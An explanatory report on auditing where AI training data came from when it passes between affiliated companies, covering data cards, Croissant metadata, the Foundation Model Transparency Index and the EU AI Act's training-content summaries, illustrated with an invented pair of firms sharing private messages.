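# Tracing AI Training Data Between Affiliated Companies for Model Audits

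## What an audit of training data has to establish

Training data provenance is the record of where the data behind an AI model originated, who held and changed it, and on what terms the developer used it. Definitions differ slightly in what they cover. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit of widely used datasets, defines provenance to include a dataset's sourcing, its creation and licensing history, and its general characteristics. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, puts more weight on origins and processing, and includes data from every stage of training.

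A model audit is an examination of a model and its records, against stated criteria, by someone other than the team that built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose as assurance, meaning that outsiders should have good reason to believe the company's statements are accurate. This is hard to achieve for training data even when one company collected everything itself, and harder when the data came from a sister company, an investor's company, a contractor or another firm's model. The developer's files may then record only the last step of the data's history, and whoever holds the earlier records may have no duty to show them to an auditor.

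### How training works and what it leaves behind

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict text. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the developer's software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), uses the model to predict the next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights using a much smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with good answers. These examples often include synthetic data, which is text that a model generated.

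Few developers publish the details of how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3 (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). It reports pre-training the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of crawled text, academic PDFs and other material. In a "midtraining" stage, it used 100 billion tokens selected to improve code, mathematics and general knowledge, and it then trained the model on long documents. It next fine-tuned the model, partly on synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning. Finally, it trained the model to favour better answers over worse ones, and then to solve problems for a reward. Data can enter at any of these stages, and a different company may supply it at each.

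Training does not leave a list of sources in the finished model. Each weight is the sum of a huge number of tiny corrections from across the corpus, so no single weight corresponds to a particular newspaper or inbox. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that, by default, nothing in the weights links back to the data. The law firm Sidley notes in *Legal Implications in AI Development and Deployment* that a trained model generally keeps working after its developer loses access to the training data or a licence expires. A developer could also delete a file the day after training ended without affecting the product.

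There are exceptions, but a developer has to build them in. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a model that learns source tags during training, so that the developer can switch on a debug mode that names the datasets behind each answer. But the tags are the developer's own labels, so if someone had tagged a file of private messages as "partner chat data", the debug mode would return that label.

### Four questions

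Two invented companies make the problem easier to handle. Company A runs a social network and company B trains a language model. Both have the same owner, and A has given B a file of one million private messages. An auditor who arrives at B knowing none of this has four things to find out:

- Presence: did B train its model on the messages?
- Source: where did the messages originate?
- Route: which company passed them to B?
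- Permission: did the law, the contracts and the terms that users accepted allow B to train on them?

Writers on related subjects draw similar distinctions. For example, *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) treats licensing, provenance and memorization as separate issues, each with its own evidence.

If the auditor finds the file on B's servers with a delivery note from A, that largely establishes the route. It leaves open the file's presence in the training data, because developers hold plenty of data that they never train on. The Olmo team, for example, released a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens alongside the mix of about 6 trillion that it prepared for pre-training. If B's chatbot repeats one of the messages word for word, it may have been trained on the message, or it may have looked it up in A's live database. Many chatbots search a database while composing an answer,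 and the retrieved text, which Sidley calls "grounding data", leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The messages' share of the training data also matters. If they average thirty tokens each, the file contains 30 million tokens, about five millionths of a pre-training run the size of Olmo 3's. Its share would be about sixty times larger in a midtraining stage like Olmo 3's, and it might be most of the text in a small fine-tuning set. "B trained on the messages" would be true in all three cases, but an outsider's chances of noticing probably differ between them.

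Even if B did train on a certain message, the text may have come from somewhere other than A. Many people send messages like "Happy birthday, see you Saturday", and even a distinctive message could have reached the open web if its recipient pasted it into a forum. If the message originated only on A's network, how it reached B is still uncertain. A may have shared it, a contractor may have collected it, or someone may have stolen it in a breach and sold it.

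Permission can depend on any of these details. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US copyright case that Sidley summarises, the decision depended on how Anthropic got its books. The court accepted training on those it had lawfully acquired, but did not extend that protection to a library it had compiled from pirated sources. The case settled for about $1.5 billion. In England, Getty Images' main claim over training against the image-model developer Stability AI largely fell away for lack of proof that the training took place in the United Kingdom, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An auditor of a group with offices in several countries may therefore need to know which company ran the training and where its computers were.

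For A's file, the answer in the EU looks fairly clear. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, declared on 4 December in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that model training on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR", the EU's data protection law. The statement contains no exception for companies with a common owner. It is a regulator's position, not a court judgment, and it concerns people under EU law. In the United States, Elon Musk's social network X supplies its users' posts by default to train Grok, the model from Musk's AI company, according to the Tech Times article *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026). That is probably the closest real counterpart to A and B, although posts are much less private than messages.

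### Affiliates, linked firms and the ways data crosses between them

Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or if the same owner controls both, as with A and B. California's law on developers of the most advanced models uses nearly the same definition and adds that control may be indirect, through intermediaries (AGORA's text of California SB 53, 2025). The law uses the term only to add up revenue. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

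A linked firm has a tie of investment, contract or partnership to another company, but neither controls the other and no common owner controls both. It can be hard to tell a linked firm from an affiliate. US arms-export rules, in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 22. Foreign Relations § 22.120.40 Affiliate*, presume control at 25 percent or more of the voting shares unless someone else controls as much or more, and a company may rebut the presumption. Under that rule, a fund with 30 percent of company B's voting shares presumptively controls it while the other shares are scattered. If B's founder buys up 40 percent, the presumption lapses and B changes from an affiliate to a linked firm, even though the fund has sold nothing and data may flow as before. Arms-export rules have little to do with training data, and other laws set other tests, but it can be just as hard to tell which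 companies a privacy policy covers when it permits sharing "with our affiliates".

Data crosses a company boundary in at least six ways.

- A transfer within a group. LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, and Sifaoui, Naidu and Schneider (2025), in *LinkedIn shares data with Microsoft and its subsidiaries to train AI models*, found that its November 2025 privacy policy widened the exchange of personal data across Microsoft's services and added GitHub to the list of affiliates. Country matters here. According to PPC Land's *LinkedIn expands AI training to include user data starting November 3*, LinkedIn does not share the data of members in the United Kingdom and certain other countries with affiliates for training unless it gives them additional notice.
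- A transfer to a firm in which the founders have invested, the path by which OkCupid users' photos allegedly reached the AI company Clarifai, as Inside Privacy reported in *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice*.
- Delivery by a contractor, who may have collected the data, bought it or assembled it from other people's collections. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, observe that the original provenance often disappears when someone bundles hundreds of datasets into one.
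- A merger. If B absorbed A, the messages would belong to B without any file having moved, and the auditor would find no transfer to ask about. The users would still have accepted A's terms.
- A checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights from which training can continue. If A trained a model on the messages and gave B the checkpoint, B could truthfully state that it had never received a single message. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if that model has had an audit too.
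- The outputs of another model, which B may use as training text (a practice called distillation), adding what Hohensinner and colleagues describe as a second layer of unknown sources.

Labels can be wrong even where none of this has happened. MIT's *Data Provenance for AI*, an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets, found that popular hosting sites had licence omission rates above 68 percent and error rates above 50 percent. Outsiders can inspect and correct those public datasets. A private delivery between two companies gets less scrutiny, so there is no strong reason to expect its paperwork to be better.

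### Who wants the answer

Regulators want to know where training data came from because their remedies depend on it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which is made up of the EU's national privacy regulators, lists what those regulators can order after unlawful training: a fine, a temporary limit on processing, erasure of the offending part of a dataset or, where that is not possible, erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself. To order erasure of only part of a dataset, a regulator has to know which records came from A and whether B can separate them from the rest. Regulators sometimes examine the data before training begins. LinkedIn told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2025 that it meant to train its own models on European members' data. The *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) describes a review of the company's documents that ended in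 a series of recommendations.

Promises not to train pose a different difficulty, because checking one means establishing that something is absent from a model, and it is not obvious how an outsider would do that. Several companies that had planned to use material from private messages have now committed not to, and the Data Protection Commission intends to make sure they comply. In November 2026, X confirmed that it had suspended training on information about other people gathered by its Grok Bot agent, according to *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (EconoTimes, citing Politico).

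Under the GDPR, people can ask a developer to delete their data if it was processed unlawfully, subject to conditions. Someone who wrote a message on A's network may never have heard of B, so they need to know the route their data took to know whom to ask. Data is also harder to remove from a model than from a file, and Longpre and colleagues judged in 2024 that methods for removing it after training were of limited reliability.

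Rightsholders, such as authors and publishers, want compensation, control and credit, a phrase Longpre and colleagues repeat from artists' campaigns. They would use an audit's findings to negotiate a licence or to sue. A copyright claim depends on whether the defendant had access to the work, so the identity of the training datasets is critical evidence.

Business customers want protection from third-party claims. A company that licenses data for training will want a warranty that the supplier had the right to provide it, and often an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the cost if a third party sues. Sidley recommends both. The EDPB expects a company that deploys someone else's model in Europe to consider the source of the data, including whether the data came from a breach and whether a court or regulator has already found an infringement. A declaration by the maker of a high-risk AI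 system that it complies with data protection law may help but is not conclusive. Investors and insurers have similar reasons to ask about training data.

Safety evaluators need to know whether a model has already seen their tests, because a model trained on the questions will score well for the wrong reason. Ettinger and colleagues point to experiments on models with undisclosed training data, in which reinforcement learning worked as well with spurious rewards as with true ones. Test material hidden in the midtraining data could explain this result. An evaluator who found that a test overlapped with the training data would discard the test or write new questions.

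### Six kinds of evidence

How much an auditor can conclude depends partly on how much they must take on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels on roughly this basis and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level.

The easiest evidence to get is what developers write about their own data, but it often gives little detail. In the table of music systems in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, 43 of 105 rows give only a code for undisclosed, in-house or web-collected data. Disclosures required by law cover some of the same information and are backed by penalties. Statistical tests check the finished model for traces of particular data, and *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) presents one for data owners who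 suspect unauthorised fine-tuning. An owner can also plant marks in a file before sharing it and search for them in the model later. Records made during training can link a model to its training data, and *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers log the sources, collection method and licence of each part of the corpus, along with the approvals for using it. Investigators and courts with the power to compel disclosure can demand the contracts and emails that passed between A and B.

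## Documents that developers write about their own data

Dataset documentation was first meant to help engineers choose suitable data, and auditors began using it later. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that dataset creators answer about fifty questions on why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, who will receive it and who will maintain it. They took the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a datasheet describing its operating characteristics and test results.

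Several of these questions apply directly to company A's messages. They cover whether the dataset includes people's non-public communications, whether those people were notified, whether they consented, and whether the creators collected the data from them directly or through third parties. A's staff would answer "directly" to the last question and B's staff "through a third party", so an auditor with both datasheets could see that the data had been transferred. Another question is whether the dataset will go to third parties outside the entity "on behalf of which the dataset was created". A's staff could answer no if they think of the file as made for the common owner, even though it went from one company to another.

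Gebru and colleagues did not design datasheets for audits, and they state that a datasheet is not meant to track provenance or prove what a dataset contains. When they tested the questions with product teams at two large US technology companies, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions that were grouped together, so the researchers spread those questions across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about compliance with factual ones.

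In *Data Cards* (2022), Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson adapted the idea for everyday use in a large company. A data card is a structured document in which those who hold a dataset describe its origin, content and permitted uses. Over two years, the three worked with 12 teams on 22 cards and developed a template with 31 themes, including the original upstream sources, access restrictions and retention policies. They recommend asking about each theme at three levels of detail. For sensitive data, the questions are whether the dataset contains any, then which kinds and whether the team collected them on purpose, and finally why the team included them. Teams found questions about their own reasons and decisions the hardest to answer. One such question would be why A gave its messages to B.

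The same researchers watched how people filled in the cards. Staff often copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the blank template, which spread any errors to the new card. They also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. So two cards that agree may not be independent evidence, and "N/A" in the source field may mean that nobody knew. The researchers also found that staff preferred documenting new datasets to going back over old ones, because people forget the details, so it helps to check whether a card was written at the time of collection or years later.

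### A data card for company A's file

Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook* includes a blank template. The table below gives two invented sets of entries for some of the template's fields. The first is what A's staff might write if they were thorough, and the second is what B's staff might write if they wanted to disclose as little as possible without lying.

| Field | Thorough entry by A | Minimal entry by B |
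|---|---|---|
| Publishing organisation | Company A | Company B |
| Dataset owner's affiliation | Messaging team, company A | Data team, company B |
| Sensitivity type | User content; personally identifiable information | User content |
| Collection method | Others: export from A's own message database | Taken from other existing datasets |
| Source | Private messages between users of A's network | Partner chat data |
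| Dates of collection | January to June 2025 | January to June 2025 |
| Number of instances | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Access type | Others: delivered to company B in July 2025 | Internal, restricted |

The template's options for the collection method include scraping, crowdsourcing, collection by a vendor and data taken from other existing datasets, but not data received from an affiliate. B's staff can truthfully tick "Taken from other existing datasets" without mentioning A. The access field has a similar problem, because it distinguishes internal from external access without defining either, and a corporate group may consider all its companies internal.

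The dates and number of instances on B's card could reveal more than B's staff intended. If the card lists exactly 1,000,000 messages from a six-month period, and A's records show an export of the same size from the same months, both probably describe the same file. If B removed duplicates or filtered the messages first, the counts will no longer match, and the dates alone are weaker evidence.

### Model cards and machine-readable metadata

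A model card is a description of a finished model, usually written by the team that built it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposes several sections, including intended use, performance, evaluation data and training data. It notes that the training data section may "not be possible to provide in practice", in which case the developer should at least describe how factors such as demographic groups are distributed in the data. B could meet this minimum without naming any datasets.

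Other formats are meant for software as well as people. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard description that accompanies a dataset without changing the data. It builds on Schema.org, a vocabulary for describing web content to search engines (*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, 2024). A Croissant file has four parts: general information such as the licence and creators, a list of the data files, the structure of the records, and machine learning details such as which records are for training and which are for testing.

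In February 2026 the industry consortium MLCommons released version 1.1 of the *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026), which adds machine-readable provenance and is meant to support chain-of-custody checks. It uses PROV-O, a web standard for recording which people and processes produced a piece of data, and from what earlier data. The specification also covers conditions of use. In principle, a single file readable by an auditor's software could record A's export, the delivery to B and the terms that A's users accepted.

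But people still have to enter most of that information. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the large data-sharing platforms generate Croissant metadata only after someone uploads the dataset, which rules out company data under confidentiality agreements. The tool it presents runs on the company's computers. It works out the file sizes, column types and record structure from the data, and in tests its results matched reference metadata 97 to 100 percent of the time. The user supplies the creator, licence and description. No tool could work out the route the data took in the same way, because a file of messages need not contain any trace of how it was delivered.

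The tool calculates a checksum for each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. If A and B each kept the checksum of the file they sent or received, an auditor could confirm that the two files were identical. But compressing a file also changes its checksum, so a mismatch would not prove that the underlying data differed.

Croissant metadata is now very common. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires it for new datasets, and the ODI, a British open data institute, counts more than 800,000 datasets with it on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. Hugging Face generates the metadata automatically, so the figure is probably a poor measure of how many people have recorded where their data came from.

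Some companies have written a standard closer to what an auditor of A and B would need. The Data & Trust Alliance's *Data Provenance Standards* cover eight items: source, legal rights, privacy and protection, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and restrictions, and lineage. Each dataset also gets a unique identifier, which would help an auditor follow a file after someone renames it. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) want provenance records to name the people, processes and systems involved at every stage, and to include digital signatures or checksums that reveal tampering. Signed bills of materials serve a similar purpose. They noted in September 2025 that work on machine-readable formats for provenance records was unfinished.

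### How much developers fill in

Many models have no card. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study by Liang and co-authors that analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that only 44.2 percent of the models on the site had one. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports an earlier count of 55,280 models, of which 39.6 percent had a card. In its sample of 378 cards, about 58 percent had a section on training data, and about 30 percent of those sections were empty. Most models on Hugging Face come from small teams and hobbyists, so these figures may not apply to a company like B.

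The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual scorecard of large companies, run mainly from US universities. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers searched public documents for the other six. Two people scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89.4 percent of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had also made many of the indicators stricter.

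Twelve indicators concern how the company acquired its data. Five more cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether outsiders can access it, and whether anyone could reassemble it.

| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
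| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Only IBM names the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals by other developers. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure but can't be the whole explanation, since IBM earned every point for training data and others earned none.

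xAI, which trains Grok on posts from X, is the most relevant case here. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, the Index's detailed record for Grok 3, gives the company zero on all 20 indicators about training data (the 17 above and three on data processing). The nearest thing the researchers found to an answer about user data was xAI's privacy policy, which allows the company to disclose what people type into Grok to "our related companies". This clause is about data leaving xAI, and the passage does not name the related companies.

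Even a perfect score would not necessarily reveal a transfer like A's. The indicators cover the five largest sources of each type of data, and A's file is a few millionths of a pre-training run. It's also unclear which type the file would belong to. The Index's categories include data from the developer's own products and data licensed from external parties. A's network isn't B's product, and B might not regard its sister company as an external party or have a licence from it. A developer could honestly put the file under "other", or might carelessly leave it out because no category seemed to fit.

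### What gets lost between holders

Suppose that company A describes its messages accurately in a data card and sends them to a contractor, who prepares them for company B. The contractor merges the messages with forum posts and customer service chats, names the result "Conversational English 2" and writes a new card giving the source as "several online platforms". B's engineers filter the collection, mix it with web pages and record only the contractor's name for it. B's published model card lists it as "licensed data". Nobody has lied, but an outsider who starts from the model card cannot trace the data back to A.

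Permissions can get lost too. The contractor might attach its own licence to the collection, and B's lawyers might check only that one. When the Data Provenance Initiative audited public text datasets, it traced each one back to the licence its creators had chosen and found that the licence shown on the hosting site was often missing or wrong.

Even a correctly copied licence can mislead, because the dataset may contain other datasets with stricter terms. In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (2025), LG AI Research used AI agents to trace these chains of datasets. Of 2,852 datasets whose own licences seemed to allow commercial use, only 605 (21 percent) still qualified after LG also checked the datasets they were built from. These datasets were public, so the agents could follow links between pages. In a private chain, an auditor would have to ask each company for its records.

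If A delivers the file directly, there are fewer steps, but B may describe everything it receives from the group as "data from our products". An answer only slightly more specific would meet the Transparency Index's standard. Its sample satisfactory answer about user data names two sources, a chatbot and a social media platform. The sample doesn't distinguish public posts from private messages, the distinction that matters most for permission in A's case.

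Version 1.1 of Croissant could prevent some of these losses if every holder kept the earlier entries and added its own. If even one holder starts a new file without those entries, the next holder may not notice that anything is missing.

### How far an auditor can rely on them

Voluntary documents are quick to write. Al Attrach and colleagues estimate that writing Croissant metadata by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes per dataset. The documents can also include details that no test of the finished model could recover, such as the date of a delivery or the reason for it. An auditor can read them before asking the company for anything.

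The main objection to these documents is that usually nobody checks them. The Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose and does not audit their training data. Pushkarna and colleagues at first assigned two reviewers to each new card, but the reviewers didn't know the datasets and their comments were largely speculative. Companies generally face no penalty for leaving a field blank in a voluntary document, while filling it in can hurt the company. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet may expose its author's company to legal risk. The EU changes these incentives somewhat by requiring a public summary of training content.

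Given these incentives, an admission is much stronger evidence than silence. If B's card names A as the source of a million private messages, an auditor can probably believe it, since B had little to gain by making it up. It is still worth asking B about the entry, because someone might have copied it from another card. The entry would be good evidence of source and route, but not of presence.

If B's card doesn't mention A, the auditor has learned very little. Suppose the auditor initially put the chance that B trained on the messages at 50 percent, and that a company in B's position would name its sister company as a source one time in thirteen, the share of companies in the Index that name their licensed sources. Finding no mention of A should then lower the auditor's estimate only to 48 percent. The one-in-thirteen figure is a rough stand-in, but the conclusion would be similar for any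 developer that rarely names its sources.

A developer's description of its training data is much more reliable when the data is public. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo models, so anyone can download it, search for a sentence, count the documents from each source and compare the results with what the institute wrote. If the data included A's messages, the people who sent them could find them. However, a developer could train on additional data and leave it out of the release. Ruling that out would require records from the training run or enough computing power to repeat it.

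B can't do the same with private messages, because publishing them would be a worse breach of privacy than training on them. It could publish only the metadata, or let an outsider inspect the file under a confidentiality agreement. Developers get credit for such an inspection on one of the Index's indicators, but only if the outsider is financially independent of the developer, which A probably is not.

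## Disclosures that the law requires

Data cards are voluntary, but two large markets now require developers to disclose some information about their training data. The EU has required a public summary of this data for new general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026. Lawmakers wrote both laws mainly for the public, including copyright holders and consumers. Neither law requires a company to publish the contracts or delivery notes that an auditor of A and B would most like to see.

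### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The provider is the legal entity that places the model on the EU market. It must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models. The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" but need not be technically detailed. It is meant to help people use rights they already have, for example under copyright or data protection law.

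For new models, the duty began on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, and if they can't reconstruct some of the information, they have to state the gap and justify it. Free and open-source models are not exempt. The provider has to publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model.

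The summary covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. It doesn't have to cover text that a model looks up while composing an answer, unless the model is also trained on it. If B's chatbot only searched A's live message database and wasn't trained on it, B could leave the database out of the summary.

The template has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model, names any existing model it started from, and gives the date it last collected data. It also ticks a box for the amount of each type of data (text, images, audio or video). The boxes for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle box spans a ten-thousandfold range, so adding A's 30 million tokens would almost never change which box B ticks.

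The second part lists the sources, and the detail required depends on the type of data.

| Type of data | What the provider has to publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets that anyone can download free | Names and links for the large ones, a general description of the rest |
| Datasets under commercial licence from rightsholders | Whether there are any, and their modality |
| Other private datasets from third parties | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
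| Content scraped from the web | Crawler names and behaviour, collection period, types of site, a list of the largest domains |
| Data from the provider's own users | Whether the provider used any, its modality, and which services it came from |
| Output of other AI models | Names of models on the market, some information about others |
| Anything else | A description in words |

In the third part, the provider describes how it removed illegal content and respected opt-outs from text and data mining. EU copyright law allows companies to copy works for this kind of automated analysis unless the rightsholder has opted out.

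The European Commission asks for the least detail about licensed data, reasoning that the rightsholders signed the agreements and already know about them. That makes sense for a publisher, but not for someone whose words are in a dataset that another company licensed out. If a dataset fits several categories, the provider reports it only in the most relevant one, so the choice of category can determine how much the public learns.

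Open Future, a research and advocacy group, had proposed requiring exact figures for the size and composition of datasets. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it complains that the AI Office settled for broad ranges instead. The Commission says it had to protect trade secrets, and that it required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights.

### The thresholds in numbers

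A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3 percent of the public data of the same modality that the provider used. If B trains on public text datasets that total 6 trillion tokens after filtering, the threshold is 180 billion tokens. B then has to name a dataset of 200 billion tokens, but can cover one of 150 billion with a general description.

Each large dataset takes up more than 3 percent of the total, so there can be at most 33 of them per modality, and there may be none. If B used forty public datasets of equal size, each would make up 2.5 percent, and B wouldn't have to name any of them. A provider may not split a dataset to get below the 3 percent threshold. A public dataset the size of A's file would count as large only if B's public text came to less than 1 billion tokens, which is very little for training a language model.

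For scraped content, the provider lists the top 10 percent of domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. If B scraped 2 million domains, it would have to list 200,000. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so one that scraped the same 2 million would list only 1,000.

The MLex article *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10 percent rule. The rule is most naturally read as covering a tenth of all the domains. A provider that took it to mean the domains supplying the first 10 percent of the content might list very few, since a few huge sites can supply a lot of text.

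A full list of domains would help an auditor work out where B got its data. If one of A's messages also appeared on a forum in B's list, B might have got it there. But the list gives only domain names such as "example.com", not pages or individual works. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer rightsholders who ask about domains below the cut-off.

### Modified models and later versions

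A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the result. Its summary then covers only the data used for the modification and must name the original model. An auditor would have to work back from one summary to the next, and an older model may not have a summary yet. Blankvoort and colleagues had this problem with SmolLM3, a small language model that Hugging Face built from an earlier model. The summary did not include the earlier model's details, and the researchers weren't sure whether the law required them.

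If a provider keeps training a model on new data, it has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The form includes the version, the date and links to earlier versions. An auditor who saves each version could see roughly when B first reported a new type of data, and compare that date with any record of a delivery from A.

### What the AI Office can do, and what it will not check

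The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate models itself under Article 92, and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, and a company risks a fine just for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

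A provider that breaks the summary rules faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum is 300 million. For any company with a turnover below 500 million, the maximum is 15 million, which is 15 percent of turnover if the company's turnover is 100 million.

The explanatory notice rules out using these powers, when supervising the summaries, to determine whether B trained on A's messages. The AI Office will check whether the provider filled in the template correctly, without assessing individual works or checking "whether specific content has been used or not". It might object that B left a section blank or answered it vaguely. Other laws, including data protection and copyright law, govern whether B collected the data lawfully.

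A published summary is still B's own account, but a direct answer from a company that risks a fine should count for more than an empty field on a voluntary card. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that B used a certain type of data, and that a company in B's position that had used it would falsely tick "No" one time in five. A "No" should then lower the estimate to about 17 percent. The one-in-five figure is a guess, and it applies only if the question clearly covers the data, because B could otherwise tick "No" in good faith.

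The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes earlier supervision as very cooperative. Each request was titled "Simple request for information", a title Mätzler considers misleading. Providers of models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most advanced ones, got additional questions. The office also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. Someone at A or B who knew about the message file could now report it directly.

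According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said these included developers that hadn't published a summary or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company can face a fine if it still doesn't answer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral didn't immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

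*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. There appears to have been no public fine or finding over a training summary by early December 2026.

### How well providers comply

Large developers were slow to publish summaries. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* pointed out in 2025 that major providers were releasing new models without meeting the template. When Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026, they found only four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI. The researchers also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as a summary. They found nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv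 at the time that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, still reported no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

To compare the documents, the researchers broke the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives a contact address. Each check measures one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness grade. An evaluator scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and weights the score by importance. The averages are converted to letter grades from A+ to F.

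The Swiss model family Apertus did best, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. Phi-4 got 33 and 25 percent. Microsoft left out the section on user data, and answered a question about whether it had used public data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The researchers invited the four providers with labelled summaries to discuss the results. Only the Apertus team had replied by the time they wrote the paper. It confirmed the problems they had found and promised to address them in its next summary.

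The grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, not how honest it was. The evaluators scored documents and did not inspect training data. One person scored each document and a second checked the result, which is a weaker test than two people scoring separately. If a provider says it did not use a type of data, the grade excludes the follow-up checks for that type. Bria AI got an A for usefulness after reporting that it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires little information. If B wrongly ticked "No" for the category that covered A's messages, its grade might go up.

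The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin now runs a public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. On 7 August 2026, days after enforcement began, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries, of which the lab had evaluated 38. By 2 December, the tracker listed 80 summaries, of which the lab had graded 64. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none that the lab could find, up from 20 in August.

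Of the 64 graded summaries, 46 have a transparency grade in the C range. For usefulness, 26 are in the C range, 26 are in the D range, and Phi-4 still has an F. Smaller or open projects have most of the top grades. The table shows where some providers stood in December.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Models without one | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | 0 | B+ to A | A+ |
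| Google | 2 | 14 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | 4 | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | C to C+ | C |
| Anthropic | 8 | 6 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | 5 | 2 | C | C |
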